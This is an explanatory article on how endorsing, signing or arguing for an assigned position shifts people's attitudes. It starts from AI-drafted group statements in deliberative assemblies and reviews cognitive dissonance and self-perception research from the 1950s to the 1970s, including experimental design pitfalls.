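# Lasting attitude change after people endorse or defend positions they did not choose

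## What it means to endorse a position one did not choose

People sometimes sign, repeat or defend a position that someone else picked for them. Since the 1950s, social psychologists have studied how this affects people's own views, and in a number of experiments those views moved closer to the position. Researchers still disagree about whether agreeing is enough to change people's views or they have to give reasons, whether they have to believe that the position was theirs, and whether any change lasts. The subject now also matters in practice because some organisers of public consultations let AI systems write statements on behalf of a group and then ask its members to approve them.

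Suppose an online assembly is considering whether to lower the voting age to 16, a question that Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use as an example in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each member writes a short paragraph of opinion. An AI mediator, a system that drafts a common text from these opinions, sends back a paragraph in favour of votes at 16 in local elections, provided that schools teach more about politics first. One member who had been mildly against the idea reads the draft, finds little in it to object to, and signs. A month later, in a survey about the voting age, she says she is mildly in favour of lowering it.

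Her attitude is how far she is for or against the proposal. Researchers usually measure it with a rating, say from 0 (entirely against) to 100 (entirely in favour). The draft is a group statement, a text meant to express what the group can agree on, and ratification is the step at which the organisers ask participants to approve it. Her signature is an endorsement, which means she states that she agrees and does not have to say why. If the organisers had also asked for her reasons, she would have given a justification. The position is an assigned position because she did not select it herself, but it is a mild case because the mediator had her paragraph to work from and she was free to refuse. In many of the older experiments, a researcher picked the side, which was often counter-attitudinal, meaning contrary to what the person thought beforehand.

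### Signing as a check and signing as persuasion

Organisers usually want the signature as a check on the text. In 2024 about 120 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders voted on joint statements that a language model had distilled from their own contributions. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* that both the AI and the human experts could have introduced errors or bias, and that the final vote guards against this. The vote involved no AI, and every participant rated their agreement with every statement on a five-point scale. At least 90% of the participants on every side agreed with each of five demands to world leaders.

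A signature can serve as a check, giving evidence of views people already held, since they would presumably have refused to sign if the AI had misjudged them. Signing can also be part of a process of persuasion, in which a person's views move towards the text while she reads it, when she signs it or in the weeks that follow.

A person can sincerely accept a position and still change her view after endorsing it. Suppose that a draft stands at about 60 on the 100-point scale, and that people will sign anything within 20 points of their own view. One member already stands at 60, so he signs and his view stays the same. Another is mildly against the draft, at 45. She also signs sincerely, because 60 is within her range, and then her view drifts to 60. A month later both members give the same answer. Researchers who have only the signatures and the later answers cannot tell which member moved,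 or whether a whole group changed its mind or agreed all along. To find out, they need a rating from before the members saw the draft.

Persuasion also weakens the check. If reading the draft changes the member's view before she signs, her signature reflects a view that the draft helped create, and a persuasive mediator could collect signatures even where it had misread the group. How much this matters depends on what the organisers want to claim. Present agreement may be enough for a joint letter to politicians, but it does not show that the AI found an agreement that already existed. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) draws a related distinction between AI that discovers consensus among positions people have written and AI that generates consensus statements, which risks replacing human deliberation. Other critics, whose work *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation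 with LLMs* (2026) reviews, object to relying on endorsement alone and want participants to be able to trace and contest how the system represents them.

High endorsement and opinion change have occurred in the same experiments. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked participants "do you personally agree with this statement?" Participants endorsed the AI's statements more strongly than those of human mediators, and participants' positions on the issues were closer together after the deliberation than before it.

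### Four routes by which a view can move

If the member's view did change, signing may not have caused the change. She also read some arguments and learned that other people in the assembly could accept them. Researchers separate such influences by randomly assigning people to groups that differ in only one step.

| Route | One group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the arguments | Reads the statement, with no hint of who supports it | Reads an unrelated text |
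| Learning what others think | Reads the statement and sees how many members support it | Reads the statement without that figure |
| The act of endorsing | Reads the statement, sees the figure and receives a request to sign | Reads and sees the same, but receives no request |
| Producing reasons | Receives a request to sign and to write down why | Receives a request to sign only |

To isolate the effect of endorsing a position, researchers have to compare everyone who was asked to endorse it, whether or not they signed, with people who were not asked. If 80 out of 100 people sign a statement, those 80 probably agreed with it more from the start. Comparing them with the 20 who refused would mistake that existing difference for an effect of signing. The fair comparison is between all 100 and another 100 who were not asked.

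The effect of reading a statement is hard to separate from the effect of learning what others think, because the label "group statement" already implies that others may accept the text. In a comparison by Tessler and colleagues, people exchanged opinions directly, without a mediator, and their views did not converge, so knowing what the others thought was apparently not enough. But that comparison removed both the drafted text and the approval of it, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The experiment in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) comes closer to isolating social information. Participants took part in a persuasive dialogue alongside another listener, an AI agent, and their attitudes moved further when the agent came to agree with the argument than when it kept disagreeing.

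*The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) has the clearest design for separating the effect of endorsing a position from the effect of giving reasons for it. Participants reviewed their answers to a political survey after the researchers had secretly moved some of their marks on the scale. This method relies on choice blindness, the failure to notice that an answer shown as one's own is not the one that one gave. Some participants only read each statement aloud and confirmed where their mark stood, while the rest also explained their answer. Any additional attitude change among those who explained must then come from the explaining, or from something that goes with it, such as spending longer on the question.

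Writing about a topic may shift people's positions even when nobody has assigned them a side. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), one group wrote for seven minutes about their view of a policy, what they knew and did not know, and how an opponent might reason. Their positions were then slightly more extreme than those of a group who had watched an irrelevant video, by 0.14 standard deviations in an exploratory test. This complicates the last comparison in the table. If signers who give reasons move further than signers who do not, the cause could be arguing for the assigned position or merely thinking and writing about the topic. Adding a group who write whatever they like about the topic would help to distinguish the two explanations.

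### Measuring whether a change lasts

The usual design takes one rating before anyone sees the text, another within minutes of the signing, and a private one days or weeks later. For comparison, the researchers also follow people who signed nothing, or statements that nobody tampered with or asked about. The effect of signing is then a difference between two differences:

effect = (signers' later rating − signers' earlier rating) − (others' later rating − others' earlier rating)

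If signers' average rises from 45 to 55 while the others' rises from 45 to 49, the estimated effect of signing is 10 − 4 = 6 points. The 4-point rise in both groups could come from the week's news or from having answered the same question before.

Much of the older research leaves it uncertain where a given person started. Strandberg points out that some experimenters had measured the original attitude months earlier, others had only a separate control group for comparison, and others asked people to judge how far they had moved. Strandberg took ratings before the survey session, about five minutes after it and a week after it, and included statements that the researchers did not alter. In the first of two experiments, ratings of these unaltered statements had moved by only about one millimetre on average, on a 100-millimetre scale, when people rated them again minutes later. A sizeable shift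 on the altered statements therefore could not come from a general tendency for ratings to vary.

A rating taken partway through an experiment can show when views changed. Besides the writers and the video-watchers, the experiment by Li and colleagues had a group who talked to a chatbot that asked them reflective questions. Everyone then joined a group discussion. The average change from start to finish was much the same in the chatbot group (0.73 points on a seven-point scale) as among the video-watchers (0.79). With only the first and last ratings, the chatbot would seem to have made no difference. But the rating taken before the discussion shows that the chatbot group had already moved by 0.42 points, compared with 0.24 in the video group. The video-watchers then moved more than the chatbot group during the discussion. The video was unrelated to the policy, yet 17.4% of those who watched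 it had changed their answer before the discussion. These averages count movement in either direction, so ordinary wavering is enough to raise them above zero.

### Demand effects

A demand effect is a change in answers that occurs because participants guess what the researcher wants. Suppose 100 people sign a statement and nobody's attitude changes, but 30 of them suspect the study is about persuasion and each add 10 points to their next rating to be helpful. The average rises by 3 points. Comparing them with people who signed nothing does not reliably remove this effect, because those people have fewer clues about the study's purpose.

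Experimenter demand effects tend to be small when measured directly. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, changed what participants believed the researchers were hoping for in 11 standard tasks, and estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. That is about 3 points on a 100-point scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, a set of studies with over 12,000 participants, telling people the purpose of the study did not change the treatment effects. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from the evidence so far that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

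This is reassuring about people guessing the hypothesis, but less so about signatures. A person who has just signed something may want to appear consistent with it, to the organisers or to herself, without thinking about the hypothesis at all. A private rating some weeks later, ideally in a survey that seems unconnected to the first, removes much of that pressure. But if a shift of 10 points has disappeared after a month, it may have been only politeness, or a real change that wore off.

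### Regression to the mean

Ratings vary partly by chance. A person whose settled view is 50 may answer 40 on a bad morning and 60 on a good one. Among 100 such people, half might answer 40 and half 60. A researcher who wants to study opponents might then pick the 50 who answered 40 and have them sign a statement in favour. Even if signing has no effect, about half of these 50 will answer 40 at the next rating and the rest 60, so their average will rise by 10 points, from 40 to 50. This is regression to the mean, in which people selected for an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one next time. A comparison group with the same low first answers who signed nothing would also rise by 10 points, showing that signing did not cause the change.

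Regression to the mean is especially easy to mistake for attitude change when the text is a group statement. A statement that expresses common ground will often lie near the middle of the group's opinions. Members whose first answer happened to be far from the middle will tend to answer closer to it the second time, and so closer to the statement, even if they never read it.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed that regression to the mean can look like conformity. They had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each face, the students heard that a group rating was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. A computer assigned each face a "group rating" above, below or equal to the student's own. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, a standard analysis showed their ratings moving towards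 the group ratings (p < 0.001). Although the sample was tiny, this could not have been conformity, because the students had never seen the group ratings. A face with a very high first rating could hardly receive a higher group rating, so most such faces went into the "group rated it lower" set, and their ratings then fell by chance. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared only faces with matching first ratings or included the first rating in the regression.

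A group's opinions can also converge simply because its members answered the same questions twice. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared participants in two large online deliberations, which spanned 32 countries, with control groups who only filled in both surveys. The controls' opinions consistently converged, while the participants' opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others. So when the signers of a group statement end up closer together, their convergence can count as persuasion only to the extent that it exceeds that of people who answered the same questions twice without seeing the statement.

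## 1954 to 1972: Arguing an assigned position, and the theory of cognitive dissonance

The psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had noticed that debaters who had to defend a side they disagreed with often seemed to end up agreeing with it. In 1954 they published an experiment that compared people who spoke for an assigned position with people who only took in the same arguments. About a month beforehand, the participants had estimated how many commercial cinemas would still be open in three years, how much meat would be available that year, and when someone would find a cure for the common cold. Joseph (1970) reports in *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude* that the speakers changed their estimates for cinemas and meat significantly more than the passive group did. Both groups changed their estimates for the cold cure about equally, although speakers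 who changed theirs tended to become more confident in the new estimate.

Both groups encountered the same arguments, so something about speaking must have caused the extra change. But the speakers had to put the position into words and also state it to an audience, and either could have mattered. The topics were also forecasts, such as the size of the meat supply, which few people hold with much conviction. Opinions on issues like the voting age may be harder to change.

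King and Janis (1956) next tried to separate the effect of stating a position from that of finding words for it, by comparing people who improvised a speech with people who read a prepared one aloud. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) report in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* that the improvisers' opinions changed more than those of people who concentrated on delivering a script or people who only listened. The readers had also voiced the position in public, so voicing it could not explain the improvisers' greater change. This was early evidence that producing reasons changes opinions more than stating agreement alone.

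### How people might persuade themselves

Janis and King attributed their results mainly to mental rehearsal and the invention of new arguments. On this account, a person who has to improvise a case convinces herself. Psychologists now call this self-persuasion, meaning attitude change caused by arguments a person produces rather than hears.

Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, lists the main proposed explanations for how arguing an assigned position might change attitudes. Someone who accepts the task may start looking for points in favour of her side and stop looking for objections, which Janis and his colleagues called biased scanning. She may also remember the supporting points better, or trust an argument more because it seems to be her own. And unlike a stranger writing for a general audience, she can choose arguments that fit what she already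 believes.

Greenwald's own experiments suggest that some of the change can begin before a person has argued for anything. In the main one, 50 students said whether they preferred a general or a specialised college education and then learned which side they would have to defend in an essay. Before writing, they judged ten arguments from both sides and gave a reason for each judgment. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments that supported it, while those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about as many arguments from each side.

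Greenwald then measured their opinions on a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favoured specialised education. Among students who had initially preferred a general education, those assigned to argue for specialisation averaged 10.15 and those assigned to argue for general education averaged 6.87, although none of them had written the essay. Greenwald had worried that students in a preliminary version could guess its purpose, so in the main experiment he told students to judge each argument on its merits, whichever side it supported. The assignment then had a weaker effect on their judgments of the arguments, but the difference in final opinions was no smaller. Accepting an assignment may therefore change how people weigh the other side's arguments, even if they never produce their own.

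Improvising an argument has not always changed people's attitudes more than reading one. King and Janis had suggested that improvising might work by weakening the objections people normally raise in their heads. Little (1972) tested this idea in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, first with speeches and then with letters. People who improvised tended to produce more objections than people who read the material, and in general their attitudes moved no further. Improvising had an advantage only when Little explicitly told participants to argue against the material. So when improvising does persuade people more than reading, a lack of objections is probably not the reason.

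Greenwald cites a 1967 experiment by William Watts as evidence that people who take an active part in making a case keep their new opinion longer than people who only receive a message. This fits the self-persuasion account, since people may remember their own arguments better than someone else's. But this is only a comparison between two kinds of persuasion, and the change that lasts longer can still fade.

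Ten years later, Watts (1977), in *Intelligence and opinion change through active participation*, tested whose opinions change most after writing. The 79 participants wrote an essay from scratch, wrote one around three points that Watts supplied, or read persuasive messages. Higher verbal ability went with more opinion change among those who wrote from scratch and less among those who read, both immediately and two weeks later. Among those given the three points, higher verbal ability did not go with more change. This fits the idea that people persuade themselves with their own arguments, since those who cannot think of good arguments would then be less persuaded.

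### The theory of cognitive dissonance

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger published a theory in which arguments matter much less, and people change their minds because what they believe clashes with what they have said or done. The clash produces cognitive dissonance, a discomfort that people try to relieve. Two thoughts are dissonant if, leaving everything else aside, the opposite of one would follow from the other. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, an article for general readers, Festinger wrote that dissonance drives a person to change her opinions or behaviour, much as hunger drives her to eat. He also used the theory to explain why people tend to like an option more after freely choosing it.

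Festinger and Carlsmith work through the case of a person who privately believes one thing and publicly says the opposite. Her belief alone would lead one to expect her to say what she believes, so the belief and the statement are dissonant. Any payment, threat or good reason that led her to make the statement is consonant with it, meaning that it fits with her having made it. They suggest thinking of the total dissonance as a fraction:

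total dissonance = D / (D + C)

Total dissonance is D/(D + C), where D is the sum of the dissonances that involve a particular thought, weighted by importance, and C is the sum of the consonances. Suppose the clash between belief and statement counts for 4. If a small payment counts for 1, total dissonance is 4/5, or 0.8. If a large payment counts for 12, it is 4/16, or 0.25. Nobody can measure thoughts in such units, so the formula predicts only that the small payment leaves more dissonance than the large one, not how much more.

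She cannot take back what she said, but she can change her belief to match it. The pressure to do so increases with the total dissonance. The theory therefore predicts the most attitude change when the payment is barely large enough to make her speak, because if she were paid more, she could tell herself that she did it for the money.

### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith tested this prediction on 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour filling a tray with spools, emptying it and refilling it, and another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then falsely told them that the study compared students who began the tasks without expectations to students who had first heard, from someone posing as a previous participant, that the tasks were enjoyable.

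The experimenter then became hesitant and embarrassed, and told students in the two paid groups that the person who normally talked to the next participant could not come that day. The experimenter offered students in one group one dollar, and those in the other twenty dollars, to do it and be on call in future. Students who agreed took a sheet of phrases such as "it was very enjoyable" and spoke to a young woman in the waiting room, who was working for the researchers. She said a friend had found the experiment boring, and most students replied with something like "Oh, no, it's really very interesting." The control group did the same tasks but told nobody about them.

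Afterwards, every student met an interviewer who appeared to be running a separate survey for the psychology department and did not know which group the student was in. The students rated, on scales from −5 to +5, how enjoyable the tasks had been and how much they would like to take part in a similar experiment.

| | Control | One dollar | Twenty dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the tasks | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
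| Wish to take part again | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The one-dollar group's enjoyment ratings differed significantly from those of both the control group (p = 0.02) and the twenty-dollar group (p = 0.03). The differences in desire to take part again were about as large, but individual answers varied more, so the evidence was weaker. The groups hardly differed in how much they thought they had learned, a question unrelated to the lie.

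The separate interview reduces the risk of a demand effect, since the students had less reason to think their answers concerned the lie. The exclusions are more worrying. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 students who were suspicious, refused the job, told the woman the truth, or in one case asked for her phone number and wanted to wait for her. Seven were in the one-dollar group and four in the twenty-dollar group, which left 20 students in each of the three groups. If the excluded students had found the tasks as dull as the control group did, including them would lower the one-dollar average to about +0.88 and the twenty-dollar average to about −0.12. The gap between the paid groups would shrink from 1.4 points to 1.0.

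The experiment gives partial answers to two of this subject's main questions. Students did not have to believe the position was their own for their attitudes to change, since they knew that the experimenter had supplied it and that they were being paid to say it. Nor did they have to give many reasons, since they could largely repeat the phrases on the sheet. The experiment does not show whether the change lasted, because the interview took place minutes after the lie and the researchers then explained the deception.

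### Why the result surprised people, and the reply

Many psychologists thought of attitude change in terms of reward. If a payment makes an activity more attractive, or encourages people to work harder at their arguments, a bigger payment should change their minds more. Herbert Kelman expected this in an experiment published in 1953, but found that the larger reward produced less change. More people had complied when the reward was larger, though, so the people who complied in each group were different kinds of people to begin with. Festinger and Carlsmith's comparison was cleaner because nearly everyone in both paid groups told the lie.

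They also checked whether self-persuasion could explain the result, since the students who received one dollar might have put more effort into the lie and so thought up more reasons to believe it. Two raters who did not know what each student had been paid assessed secret recordings of the conversations for enthusiasm, persuasiveness and time spent discussing the tasks. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on every measure. The one-dollar students had not argued any harder, though they may still have thought of more reasons in silence afterwards.

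Incentive theorists continued to link reward with persuasion. Janis and Gilmore (1965), as summarised in McGraw Hill's *Cognitive Dissonance Theory*, argued in reply that paying someone far too much arouses suspicion and guilt. A student who receives twenty dollars for a two-minute conversation may suspect that something is wrong, and this suspicion interferes with the biased scanning that would otherwise persuade him. On this view, a generous but believable payment should still produce more attitude change than a small one.

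In 1965 Milton Rosenberg found that larger payments produced more attitude change. One researcher paid participants to write an essay against their own views, and another, apparently unconnected, measured their attitudes. The following year Carlsmith, Collins and Helmreich (1966) found both this effect and its opposite in one experiment, in which male high school students praised a dull task. Smaller payments produced more attitude change when the students lied about the task in person, while larger payments produced more when they praised it in an anonymous essay. The researchers suggested that an essay may create little dissonance because a student can list arguments for the other side and think of himself as open-minded. Rosenberg suggested another reason, that writing an essay takes more complicated reasoning than telling a short lie, and so involves more rehearsal of the arguments.

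Helmreich and Collins (1968), in *Studies in Forced Compliance*, varied how far people had to stand by what they said while keeping the task equally complicated. Their 66 students strongly disagreed that the government should control family size. In the initial survey of 1,100 students, more than 95% had marked 0, 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 30. The researchers paid each of the 66 either 50 cents or $2.50 to record arguments in favour of government control, and said they would play the recordings to a large psychology class. Some students recorded anonymous audio. Others gave their names on video and either made a second tape to explain themselves or had to keep their real opinion secret until the end of term.

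In both video groups, students who received 50 cents were more favourable afterwards than those who received $2.50. The 50-cent students who had to keep quiet averaged about 19, well past the neutral point of 15. In the anonymous group the larger payment seemed to work better, but the difference was not significant. Because the researchers had selected students with extreme first answers, regression to the mean could account for some of the rise, but it should have affected all the groups. Selective refusal is harder to dismiss, because five of the six further students who declined to record anything had been offered 50 cents. Three of those five would have had to keep quiet until the end of term, so the students who stayed in that group may have been less opposed from the start.

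Helmreich and Collins turned to video after five previous attempts to obtain the dissonance effect with public essays had failed. Putting their names to the essays was supposed to make the writers feel committed to what they wrote, but this was evidently not enough to produce the effect.

### Freedom to refuse

Essays could still produce the effect if the writers had a real choice. In *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967) suspected that Rosenberg's participants had committed themselves before they heard how much they would earn. If so, the payment could not have influenced their decision, and they had little chance to refuse once they knew about it.

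In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 40 students to write in favour of a speaker ban for 50 cents or $2.50, with or without a free choice about whether to write. In the second, students wrote in favour of in loco parentis, the principle that a university may supervise students in place of their parents. Some agreed to write before hearing about the payment, as in Rosenberg's procedure, and others decided afterwards. Kuru (2011) gives the average attitude scores in slides on the two experiments. Higher scores mean attitudes closer to the essay's position.

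| Experiment and condition | 50 cents | $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| First: no free choice | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| First: free choice | 2.96 | 1.64 |
| Second: committed before hearing the payment | 2.68 | 3.46 |
| Second: free to decide afterwards | 3.64 | 2.72 |

Control groups who wrote no essay averaged 1.71 in the first experiment and 2.56 in the second. Students who could still refuse therefore differed greatly from the control group when the payment was small, while those who could not refuse did so when it was large. With about ten students in each group, none of these averages is precise. The pattern recurred with a different topic and a different way of varying choice, which suggested that the dissonance effect requires freedom to refuse. Much later, a large multi-laboratory replication did not find that free choice increased attitude change.

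### Responsibility for consequences

Freedom of choice makes a person responsible for what she says. Researchers then began to ask whether the statement must also do some harm for her attitude to change. As far as the students in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment could tell, their statements did do harm, because the woman in the waiting room believed them and went off to spend an hour on a dull task.

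Collins and Hoyt (1972) used responsibility for undesired consequences to bring the earlier results together. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, credit them with identifying this responsibility as a condition that maximised attitude change towards the assigned position. Calder, Ross and Insko (1973), in *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution*, reached the same conclusion in an experiment with 108 women who described a dull task as interesting. Payment had a clear effect on their attitudes only when the lie had bad consequences. In that case, women who had a choice changed their attitudes more when they were paid less, and women who had no choice changed them more when they were paid more.

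Jack Brehm, one of the theory's main developers, wrote in 1977 that people reduce dissonance after bringing about something they would otherwise avoid, provided they knew their actions would or could cause it. Someone who learned only afterwards that an innocent remark had done unforeseeable harm would not meet this condition.

Greenwald and Ronis argue that these revisions turned the theory into a different one. Festinger's early examples included a person who stands in the rain and sees no sign of getting wet, an inconsistency for which nobody is responsible. In the revised theory, the important conflict is between "I caused something bad" and "I am a good and sensible person," and changing an attitude protects the person's self-esteem. Greenwald and Ronis also point out that nobody had disproved the original version, and that the effects of inconsistency alone might exist but be weaker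 and harder to detect. Scher and Cooper later took the revision further in *Motivational Basis of Dissonance*, where they found evidence of dissonance even in people whose essays agreed with their own views, as long as they felt responsible for a bad result.

Daryl Bem also disputed the role of discomfort. By 1967 he was arguing, in what is called self-perception theory, that people might simply infer what they think from what they have said and the circumstances in which they said it.

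### What the theory predicts about a signature

The assembly member who was mildly against lowering the voting age has a draft that demands votes at 16, which she dislikes, and more political education in schools, which she likes. According to Festinger's original theory, the inconsistency between signing the draft and disliking votes at 16 should be enough to push her towards accepting them. Her opinion of political education should stay the same because it is consistent with signing.

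The narrower theory requires much more, starting with her knowing what she is signing and feeling able to refuse. Her signature must also make her responsible for something she does not want and could have foreseen, such as helping to persuade the government to lower the voting age. If she expects the organisers to file the statement away, she has little to feel responsible for. If her name is one of 100, she may feel that the outcome hardly depends on her. An anonymous click commits her less than a public signature does. And if the form lets her record that she opposes votes at 16, she has not really endorsed the part she rejects, so she should feel little dissonance about it.

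Her reasons for signing also matter. If she signs because she thinks that people in an assembly ought to compromise, that reason increases C in the formula, as the twenty dollars did, and so reduces the total dissonance. She can go on thinking that votes at 16 are a mistake, because she has a good explanation for having signed. A member who signs after a little friendly encouragement, without quite knowing why, should change her opinion more. She might also reduce the dissonance in another way, for example by deciding that the assembly is more important than she had thought. Festinger and Carlsmith found weak evidence of something similar, as the one-dollar students rated the experiment as more scientifically important than the twenty-dollar students did (p = 0.08).

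The self-persuasion account, by contrast, predicts that her view should stay the same if she signs without thinking of any arguments for votes at 16, even if she feels entirely responsible, because she has produced nothing that could persuade her. She may persuade herself by writing a paragraph in favour, even if the organisers pay her well for it.

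## 1965 to 1977: Self-perception theory and its dispute with dissonance

Daryl Bem proposed in 1965 that people in dissonance experiments might change their attitudes without feeling any discomfort. He explained the change by self-perception, which means working out what one thinks by observing what one has said or done. In one of his examples, a man and his wife both infer that he likes brown bread from the fact that he always eats it. In *A Critical Appraisal of Self-Perception Theory*, Sivacek (1978) traces the idea to William James, who suggested in 1890 that a boy who meets a bear knows he is afraid because he is running away.

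Bem took his account of how people know their own feelings from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Parents can teach a child the word "dog" by pointing at dogs, but they cannot point at a feeling inside the child. They have to guess at the feeling from the child's behaviour, and the child learns to name feelings from the same outward signs. Bem allowed some exceptions, such as pain bad enough to make the child cry, but he thought people are much worse at reading their inner states than they suppose.

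An observer also takes the circumstances into account. If someone is paid a lot to praise a product, the observer can infer little about her opinion. Bem applied this to Festinger and Carlsmith's students, who told a stranger that dull tasks were enjoyable. A student paid one dollar could reason that he had hardly said it for the money, so he must have liked the tasks. A student paid twenty dollars could not draw that conclusion. Bem's explanation predicts the same result as dissonance theory, but in his account the student feels no conflict because he forms his attitude only after he has spoken.

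In the early version of the theory, inner feelings played almost no part. By 1972 Bem had conceded that they matter, and said that people are like outside observers of themselves only to the extent that their inner cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable." That is more plausible, but as Sivacek complains, Bem never specified how weak the cues have to be. In one experiment, participants rated electric shocks they had escaped as more painful than those they had endured, as if they had judged the pain from their own behaviour. When other researchers repeated the experiment, people with a low tolerance for shocks did the opposite. Bem argued that these people were frightened and that their fear overrode the evidence of their behaviour. He may have been right, but he could give the same kind of explanation whenever a prediction failed.

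### Observers who reproduced the results

If people judge their own attitudes as an observer would, observers who feel no dissonance should be able to work out how participants in a dissonance experiment answered. Bem tested this with what he called interpersonal simulations. In the best known, he described Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them to estimate how much a student had enjoyed the tasks. They estimated more enjoyment for a student paid one dollar than for one paid twenty, the same pattern as in the original results.

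The observers could arrive at the right pattern from the outward facts alone, but this does not show that the students arrived at it in the same way. A doctor can tell from a limp that a patient's knee hurts, but the patient does not need to notice the limp to know that it hurts. Sivacek similarly points out that one could accept Bem's account of the observers and still believe that the participants were reducing dissonance.

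Dissonance theorists objected more specifically that the observers did not know the participant's initial attitude. R. A. Jones and colleagues repeated many of the simulations in 1968 and found that observers expected fewer people to agree for a small payment than for a large one. The observers may therefore have assumed that anyone who accepted the small payment was already fairly favourable. Suppose observers believe that 50 cents would tempt only people who stand at 40 or above on a 100-point scale, while $2.50 would also tempt people at 10. They will then give a higher estimate for the person who took 50 cents, even if they think that writing the essay changed nobody's mind. When Jones and colleagues told observers the participant's initial attitude, the pattern reversed, and observers gave more favourable estimates for the larger payment.

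Festinger and Carlsmith had not measured attitudes beforehand, so this criticism did not apply to Bem's simulation of their experiment, which was his most persuasive. Sivacek tested another explanation for that simulation's results. Observers might have taken the twenty-dollar payment as a sign that the job was unpleasant, since people rarely pay that much for a brief and reasonable favour. In Sivacek's version, a random draw fixed the payment before the student agreed to help, so the amount no longer revealed anything about the job. The difference between the observers' estimates became much smaller. I don't think this refutes self-perception theory, since the original students might have taken the same hint from the payment, but it makes the observers' success weak evidence for the particular inference Bem had in mind.

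### Forgetting the earlier attitude

Bem replied that observers should not be told the participants' initial attitudes, because the participants no longer had those attitudes in mind either. On his account, what people learn about their attitude from their latest behaviour replaces what they knew before.

Bem and Keith McConnell tested this in 1970. Students gave their opinion on whether students should control the university curriculum, and a week later they agreed to write an essay against such control. Their opinions moved towards the essay's position. When the researchers asked what they had answered the week before, the students tended to misremember their earlier answer as matching their new opinion.

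Misremembering the earlier opinion could help a change to last. Someone who remembers opposing a proposal can wonder why she changed her mind and perhaps change it back, but she has no reason to if she thinks she has been mildly in favour all along. Bem and McConnell asked about the earlier opinion soon after the essay, however, so they did not show that the new one survived. Their result is also another reason to measure attitudes beforehand. If the organisers of the voting-age assembly ask members a month later whether signing the statement changed their minds, members could sincerely answer no even if it had.

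Sivacek describes two objections to Bem and McConnell's interpretation. Green (1974) noted that the students could have changed their attitudes to relieve dissonance and only then forgotten, or kept quiet about, their earlier views. Shaffer (1975) presented evidence that people in this situation try to make their recalled answer match their current one. Someone who has just agreed to argue against student control may find it awkward to admit that she supported it last week. If she misreports her earlier answer only for that reason, she still knows her old opinion and could return to it.

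### Tests that either theory could pass

Several researchers thought they could decide between the theories by making people more aware of their earlier attitude. Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, examines two such attempts, both using essays against student control of the curriculum. Snyder and Ebbesen (1972) told some students to spend a few minutes organising their thoughts on the issue before they learned which side to defend. Ross and Shulman (1973) reminded some students, after the essay, of the opinions they had given a week earlier.

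Both studies tested the same predictions. If dissonance theory is right, people who are more aware of their old attitude should feel more inconsistency and change more to relieve it. In self-perception theory, people infer their attitude from what they did because they have little else to go on, so reminding them of the old attitude should make them change less. Snyder and Ebbesen's results fitted self-perception better, and Ross and Shulman's fitted dissonance.

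Greenwald showed that each side could just as well have made the other's prediction. A dissonance theorist could say that people find it harder to change an attitude they have just thought through, so they will relieve the dissonance in some other way. A self-perception theorist could say that behaviour reveals more when it goes against a known attitude. An observer who sees a man carrying a sign in favour of abortion rights at a demonstration will assume that he supports them. If she then learns that he is a priest who has long opposed them, she may conclude that his new conviction is especially strong.

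Greenwald saw this as a general problem. Supporters of either theory could always respond to a result that went against it by deciding that the experiment had not created the right conditions. He compared this with Skinner's definition of a reinforcer as something that makes an animal repeat a behaviour. If food does not do this, a psychologist concludes that the food was not a reinforcer on that occasion and keeps the theory unchanged. Greenwald still thought such theories could be useful for organising what people know.

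The difference in timing may matter more in practice than the dispute. Members of the assembly write down their own opinions before they see a draft, which is closer to what Snyder and Ebbesen's students did than to a reminder afterwards. If that result holds more generally, writing first should give members some protection against having their opinions changed by signing. But this was one experiment on one topic, and the students only had to think about their opinions, not write them down.

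### A pill that was supposed to cause tension

Greenwald limited his argument to what people think and say, and suggested that researchers might be able to refute dissonance theory by testing for the physical effects of dissonance. Discomfort was the one part of the theory that Bem had left out. Zanna and Cooper (1974) looked for this discomfort indirectly in *Dissonance and the pill*. If people change their attitudes because they feel tense about what they have written, they should change less when they can blame the tension on something else.

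The 77 participants were male first-year students. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe the procedure in *Misattribution of Arousal and Cognitive Dissonance*. Each student believed that the study tested a drug's effect on memory. He tried to recall 12 nonsense words and then swallowed a capsule, which contained only powdered milk. Each student read one of three statements on the consent form: that the drug might make him tense for a while, that it might make him relaxed, or that it had no side effects.

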